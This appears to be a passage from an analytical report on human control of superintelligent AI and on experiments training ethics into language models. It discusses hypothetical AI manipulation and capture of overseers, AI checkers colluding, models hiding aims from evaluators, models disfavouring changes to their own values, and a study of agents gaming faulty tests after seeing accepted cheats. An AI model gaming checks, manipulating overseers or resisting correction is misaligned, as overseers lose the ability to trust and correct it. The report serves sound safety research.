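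Clark's calculation assumes that the system adds up everyone's welfare and counts a loss of control only for the people it manipulates. If its goal included every resident's informed control over it, manipulating the council would wrong the whole town and count as a far greater loss. A system that was unsure of its goal, or expected people to catch its mistakes, would also have a reason to protect their power to stop it. These are good reasons to build such a system, but they again concern its motives.

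Clark also distinguishes trust from capture. The councillors trust the system if they leave it running because they have an accurate view of what it does and approve. If they leave it running because it has altered the reports they read, it has captured them, and their power to stop it is only formal. The two may look the same from outside. If the system becomes too complicated for anyone to judge, informed trust may become impossible, even if the system never lies.

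### Which outside checks could make people free

Some politicians now treat human control as a principle. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham says that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His first proposed guardrail is that AI does what we want and that we can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is close to the republican ideal, but it doesn't specify which humans should have control. If one government or company controlled a superintelligence, everyone else would have a human master made very powerful by the AI.

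A check can be useful without making interference impossible. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's requirement that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door "more or less without cost". Suppose the system could save 100 lives by manipulating the town's vote, but if people caught it, they would switch it off, and it could not save the 400 lives it expects to save elsewhere. Manipulation would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught were below 25% (0.25 × 400 = 100). A check that raised this chance to 50% would protect the vote, unless the system found a way to lower the chance again.

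Somebody also has to be able to use the off switch. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes technical control, the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use that ability. In the flood plain example, a board of engineers would need to see what news the system had shown each resident. It would need the legal right to disconnect the system, and members whose jobs didn't depend on the system's owner. It would also have to act before the vote, because it would be too late to discover the manipulation after the residents had moved and the town had been demolished.

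A superintelligence could make all of these conditions fail at once. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) compares it with a central bank, which has far more expertise than most politicians. Legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But if overseers can't understand or evaluate a superintelligence, they can't judge its records, its answers or whether to replace it.

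Suppose three checks each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all depend on people's ability to understand the system, and there is a 10% chance that people lack it, the chance that all three fail is 10%. Adding a fourth check that relies on this ability wouldn't help.

#### Limits that the system cannot remove

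Rost describes three conditions under which a superintelligence might accept correction. It might want to accept it, but making it want this is the alignment problem again. It might be built so that it couldn't escape however clever it was, but nobody has shown how to do this. Or it might not be capable enough to escape, which seems to contradict the idea of a superintelligence. As a possible fourth condition, Rost suggests the system might work out for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern well. Only the second and third conditions would give people power over the system that didn't depend on its motives.

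The third possibility deserves attention despite its apparent contradiction, because a system can be intelligent without being powerful. A brilliant general in prison, for example, cannot command an army. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that the law could exclude AI entirely from some decisions that need human judgment, such as criminal sentencing and asylum claims. Similarly, the flood-plain system could publish forecasts without access to the town's news, police or transport. It would then have fewer ways to interfere, although a system with superhuman powers of persuasion might be able to do so through the forecasts alone.

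Existing safeguards don't show whether stronger limits would hold. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees significant limitations in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

#### Several systems in place of one

Another option is to divide the power among AI systems. *The Digital Gorilla* recommends supporting competing open-source, public and private AI models, and Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would need several systems that check one another. A second superintelligence might detect manipulation that no human could, and explain it to the board.

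Dividing power among several superintelligences protects people only if the systems don't share the same faults or collude. Two systems that both underrate liberty could agree to treat the vote as a formality. People would also have to decide which system to believe when the systems disagreed. A tenant is safer when three landlords must all agree to an eviction than when one can order it alone, but still needs a right enforceable against all three. In a republic, the divided powers eventually answer to citizens, and several superintelligences would have to as well.

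#### Decisions that people can challenge

Pettit's remedy is to let people contest decisions, but this requires more than a right to complain. Rost describes a European Union procedure that lets national parliaments object to a proposed law. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action. The European Commission withdrew it, but gave a lack of support among governments as its reason. After reviewing the objections, it could have kept the proposal. Residents who could object to a superintelligence on these terms would still depend on its willingness to give way.

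They would also need to understand enough to know when to object. Rost separates opacity, where we lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where no human could follow the reasoning even with full access. Better research might fix opacity, but people would have to judge an incomprehensible system by its results, so Rost suggests restricting it to areas where they can. They could test a system that forecast the river's height every day within a few months. They could learn much less from a single warning of a 10% flood risk, since a year without a flood would be likely whether the true risk was 10% or 1%.

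Time limits could help keep the system's power temporary. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes sunset clauses, under which an AI's authority ends unless people renew it. Ancient Rome similarly appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months. Rost recounts that in 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. But Roman dictators were not far more intelligent than everyone else, and they had to keep living among people who expected them to step down.

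People can refuse to renew a system's authority only if they can manage without it. If a system forecasts floods well, a town may reasonably vote to let it run the pumps, then the hospital, then the police. Each vote could be fair and well informed, but after enough of them, switching the system off might kill more people than a flood would. To keep a real choice, the town would have to keep training its own engineers and doctors, even though the system did the work better.

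The town could combine these measures. The system would only publish forecasts, a separate team would check the forecasts with a different AI, any resident could challenge the system in court, and the town could disconnect it and go back to its old river gauges. The residents would then be free in Pettit's sense if the system couldn't persuade the people who ran these checks to set them aside. If it could, the only remaining protection would be the one Sparrow recommends, which is to stop the research before anyone builds such a system.

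## What experiments show about training goals and rules into AI models

If developers build a superintelligent system, people's safety will depend heavily on whether training can give it the ethics its designers chose. Gabriel predicted in 2020 that reinforcement learning, which rewards results, would suit consequentialism better than rights-based theories, because rights forbid some acts however much reward they would bring. He added that methods for combining rewards with fixed limits tend to respect the limits only approximately. If he is right, designers can't build a system first and then give it whatever ethics they like.

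But a reward doesn't have to depend on results. Designers can consequentialise a rule against lying in training by subtracting points for every lie, whatever it leads to. Because the penalty is finite, the system will still have a reason to lie when lying would earn more points than the penalty takes away.

Rewarding results doesn't reliably produce a good consequentialist either. Gabriel mentions an agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

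### Training on rewards for acts and for results

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested rewards for results and rewards for acts on language models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A reward for results might add up the two players' earnings, while a reward for acts might subtract points for defecting against a partner who just cooperated.

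Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some moral strategies carried over to other games. In Tennant's 2024 summary of the work, rule-based training carried over better than utilitarian training across four other games. This is evidence against Gabriel's prediction, at least in simple games where the system can easily tell when a rule applies.

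In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) doubt that this test proves much, because the new games resembled the original one and the training was long. They instead trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on written dilemmas. In one, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and the model must decide whether to kill him. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, worked out which option each moral theory would recommend. An and Du kept the dilemmas where the theories disagreed, used 119 for training and tested Qwen3-4B on 50 others, without telling it which theory to use.

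| Model | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| After utilitarian training | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| After rule-based training | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training for virtue ethics did not improve on the original score of 0.586. The scores in each row add up to 1 because they compare the theories with one another, so 0.964 doesn't mean the model chose the utilitarian option 96.4% of the time. An and Du report the best score each model reached during training, measured on the 50 test dilemmas themselves. The rule-based model peaked halfway through training and then got worse, so its final version would score lower than the reported figure.

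Utilitarianism was easier to teach here, as Gabriel expected, but not for the reason he gave, because a written dilemma has no real results to reward. Whichever theory they were teaching, An and Du gave the model 3 points for choosing the option that theory recommended and took away 1 point for choosing the other. They also gave up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory. Choosing correctly always earned more points than using the right words, but rewarding those words makes the model's explanations poor evidence of why it chose as it did.

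Designers can also train models on examples instead of rewards. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, worked out how a selfish player and a morally motivated player would each act in a prisoner's dilemma, then trained GPT-4o to imitate their choices. The moral player comes from an economic model in which people also care about what would happen if everyone acted as they do, a broadly Kantian idea expressed as a utility function.

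Another option is to leave the maximiser as it is and change its choices from outside. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) applies this method to agents that learned to play text-based games for reward, and reports fewer ethical violations when a separate step adjusts the agents' choices just before they act. The method resembles Nozick's side constraints and shares their main weakness, the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem.

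Together, these experiments suggest that designers can train either kind of ethics into small systems, and that what the system is rewarded for matters more than the fact that it maximises something. They provide much less evidence about whether the training would hold in a system that understood its rules better than its designers did.

### The reasons that models give

Developers also want to know how models reason about moral questions without such training. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a wide range of models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each model had to choose which of two people or groups to save. Another model sorted the models' reasons into eight consequentialist types, such as saving the most lives, and eight rule-based types, such as treating everyone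 equally.

Samway and colleagues found that about 62% of models' reasons were consequentialist when the models explained a decision after making it, compared with about 53% when they reasoned before deciding. They describe the reasoning before a decision as mostly rule-based, but by their own averages it was split almost evenly.

When the groups differed in size, the models that reasoned before deciding saved 79% of the extra people they could have saved, compared with 64% for the models that decided first. The models that reasoned first gave more rule-based reasons but acted more like consequentialists, so counting a model's reasons is a poor way to predict what it will do.

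Samway and colleagues compared six models trained to reason at length against similar models without that training. Five of the six gave more consequentialist reasons than their counterparts, and all six saved more people. This fits Gabriel's expectation, since such models usually learn by earning rewards for correct answers. But training models on people's preferences between answers moved three of four towards rule-based reasons. What people reward may therefore matter as much as the use of rewards.

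These dilemmas don't separate the two theories well. If the car will hit one group or the other, a deontologist can also choose to save five people over one. Transplant would be a better test, because the surgeon has to kill someone who is otherwise safe. The study's classification is also debatable. It counts "save the vulnerable" as rule-based, but a consequentialist who gives priority to the worse off might want to do the same.

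In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They classified the reasons in each answer using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Models gave reasons from the top two stages in 86% of answers, compared with roughly 20% for people. Overall, the stage of the reasons was fairly strongly associated with the choices. But some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues thought belonged to a lower stage.

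Some researchers suspect that training has taught models to sound morally mature without reasoning that way. If so, talking to a system may not be enough to confirm that it has good character. The mismatch is hard to measure because Kohlberg scored people's reasons for their moral choices, not the choices themselves. Two people can both appeal to universal principles and still disagree about whether a man should steal a drug for his dying wife.

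A model may also fail to keep to a theory when told to use it. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, told three models to answer as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. They asked three versions of each question, translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. This makes it risky to control a system just by naming an ethical theory in its instructions. But the three models had only 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the versions of a question raised slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between answers may have been reasonable.

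### Whether models have goals of their own

Consequentialist systems need a consistent ranking of outcomes, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models develop one without anyone designing it. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times and in both orders, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers:

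P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1 and *y* has an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

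Some of the values are alarming. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the value each model placed on different numbers of lives in each country. On these curves, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights like these, so a system could be perfectly consistent and still grossly unfair.

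Larger models were also less likely to choose outcomes in which their values would later be changed, which supports building in corrigibility early. More reassuringly, they were less likely to choose outcomes in which AI gained power by force. The models were choosing between written descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues did not find them actively resisting changes to their values.

In one experiment, researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. The result suggests that developers can change a model's values, though simulated citizens can't give the consent that real ones could.

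The main doubt is whether models hold all these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues made them answer "A" or "B", so a model with no view still had to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and also let them answer that the two were equal or that it depends. Each model gave one of these last two answers in at least 48% of comparisons, and some did so every time.

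Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. On a scale where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated, Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2 when it had to pick a side in both tests and about 0.7 when it could stay neutral in only the first. When models could stay neutral in both, many scored near zero or below, because so few firm choices remained.

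"It depends" can be a sensible answer. W. D. Ross held that duties must be weighed case by case, so on his view nobody could say whether truthfulness outweighs privacy without knowing the situation. *Mind the Gap* doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*'s finding about consistency, because it used different questions. But it makes it less likely that today's models already maximise a fixed goal.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's own ranking of values into its instructions. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking. It often moved them further away, and did so in every Claude model they tested. Designers who want a system to follow an order of priorities probably need to train it to do so.

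### How well written principles settle hard cases

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec do not settle. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, generated more than 300,000 requests in which two worthwhile values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

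Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. In more than 220,000 cases, at least two models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most models diverged widely. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency. This supports the view that developers' choices already give their models different characters.

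Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, the only detailed document of this kind that was public at the time. All five models failed the check on 1.1% of a random sample of requests. This rose to 5.1% on requests where the models disagreed strongly. The rate was 9.7% in the most divisive cases and 0.7% in the least divisive.

When five different answers all break the rules, the rules may be flawed. One principle required models to assume that users meant well, while others required them to withhold dangerous information. If a researcher asked for something that could also help a criminal, a model would break one principle by answering and another by refusing. A ranking of principles can settle some of these conflicts, but only if it covers the case and the model can tell which principles apply.

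The three models that judged the answers often disagreed about what the rules meant. Each pair agreed in only 68% to 77% of cases. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed it because leaving out important theories made it less accurate. A rule of honesty for the flood-plain system would also have to specify whether a true answer that leaves out important facts counts as honest.

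These results support D'Alessandro's doubts about relying on rules, but the requests were deliberately difficult, so the results are weak evidence about everyday use. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a new constitution. Choosing goals or virtues instead of rules would still leave conflicts, and the system would have to resolve them by its own judgment rather than by a text that people can inspect.

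### Rules among many agents

AI systems may have to work together or check one another, so it matters whether they keep to their rules in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail, like a calculator test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as described. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance with code that gave the wrong answer for that one sum.

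Agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna rarely cheated alone, but most of them did once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

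The written rule was the same throughout. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated without seeing any others do so when they were given one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The agents seem to have paid more attention to what the system rewarded than to their instructions, as one would expect from Gabriel's account of reward.

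A more innocent explanation is that an agent might take the label "accepted" as evidence that the people in charge didn't mean the rule strictly. Some agents gave this kind of reason in writing. This explanation makes them look less dishonest but no safer, because a superintelligence could likewise treat one successful manipulation as proof that manipulation was allowed.

The results also count against plans for AI systems to keep one another in check. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents that then saw these cheats copied them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When a team had one cheater and its work was not labelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat had been marked as accepted,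 82% still cheated after a warning.

Agents didn't always keep cheating. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So some models can follow a rule under this pressure, which supports those who put their hopes in training and character. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks involved programming, so the results may not apply to rules against manipulating or coercing people.

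### From today's models to a superintelligence

A system that passes every case in a test may still fail on rare occasions. If the 84 cases were independent, a perfect record would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%. A system that broke its rule against manipulation 1% of the time would have an 87% chance of manipulating at least one town out of 200. Someone can correct a programming assistant's error afterwards, but nobody may be able to correct a superintelligence that has taken control during a single lapse.

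More testing would reduce this uncertainty only if the system behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that a model could hide its real aims from evaluators. Also, no model in these studies had power that people couldn't take back. A model that refuses to manipulate an imaginary town has shown that it recognises the right answer, but the flood-plain residents need to know what it would do if manipulation would work and nobody could stop it.

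If the trends across models in *Utility Engineering* continued, a superintelligence might be less inclined to move the town by force, but harder to correct if it decided to do so.
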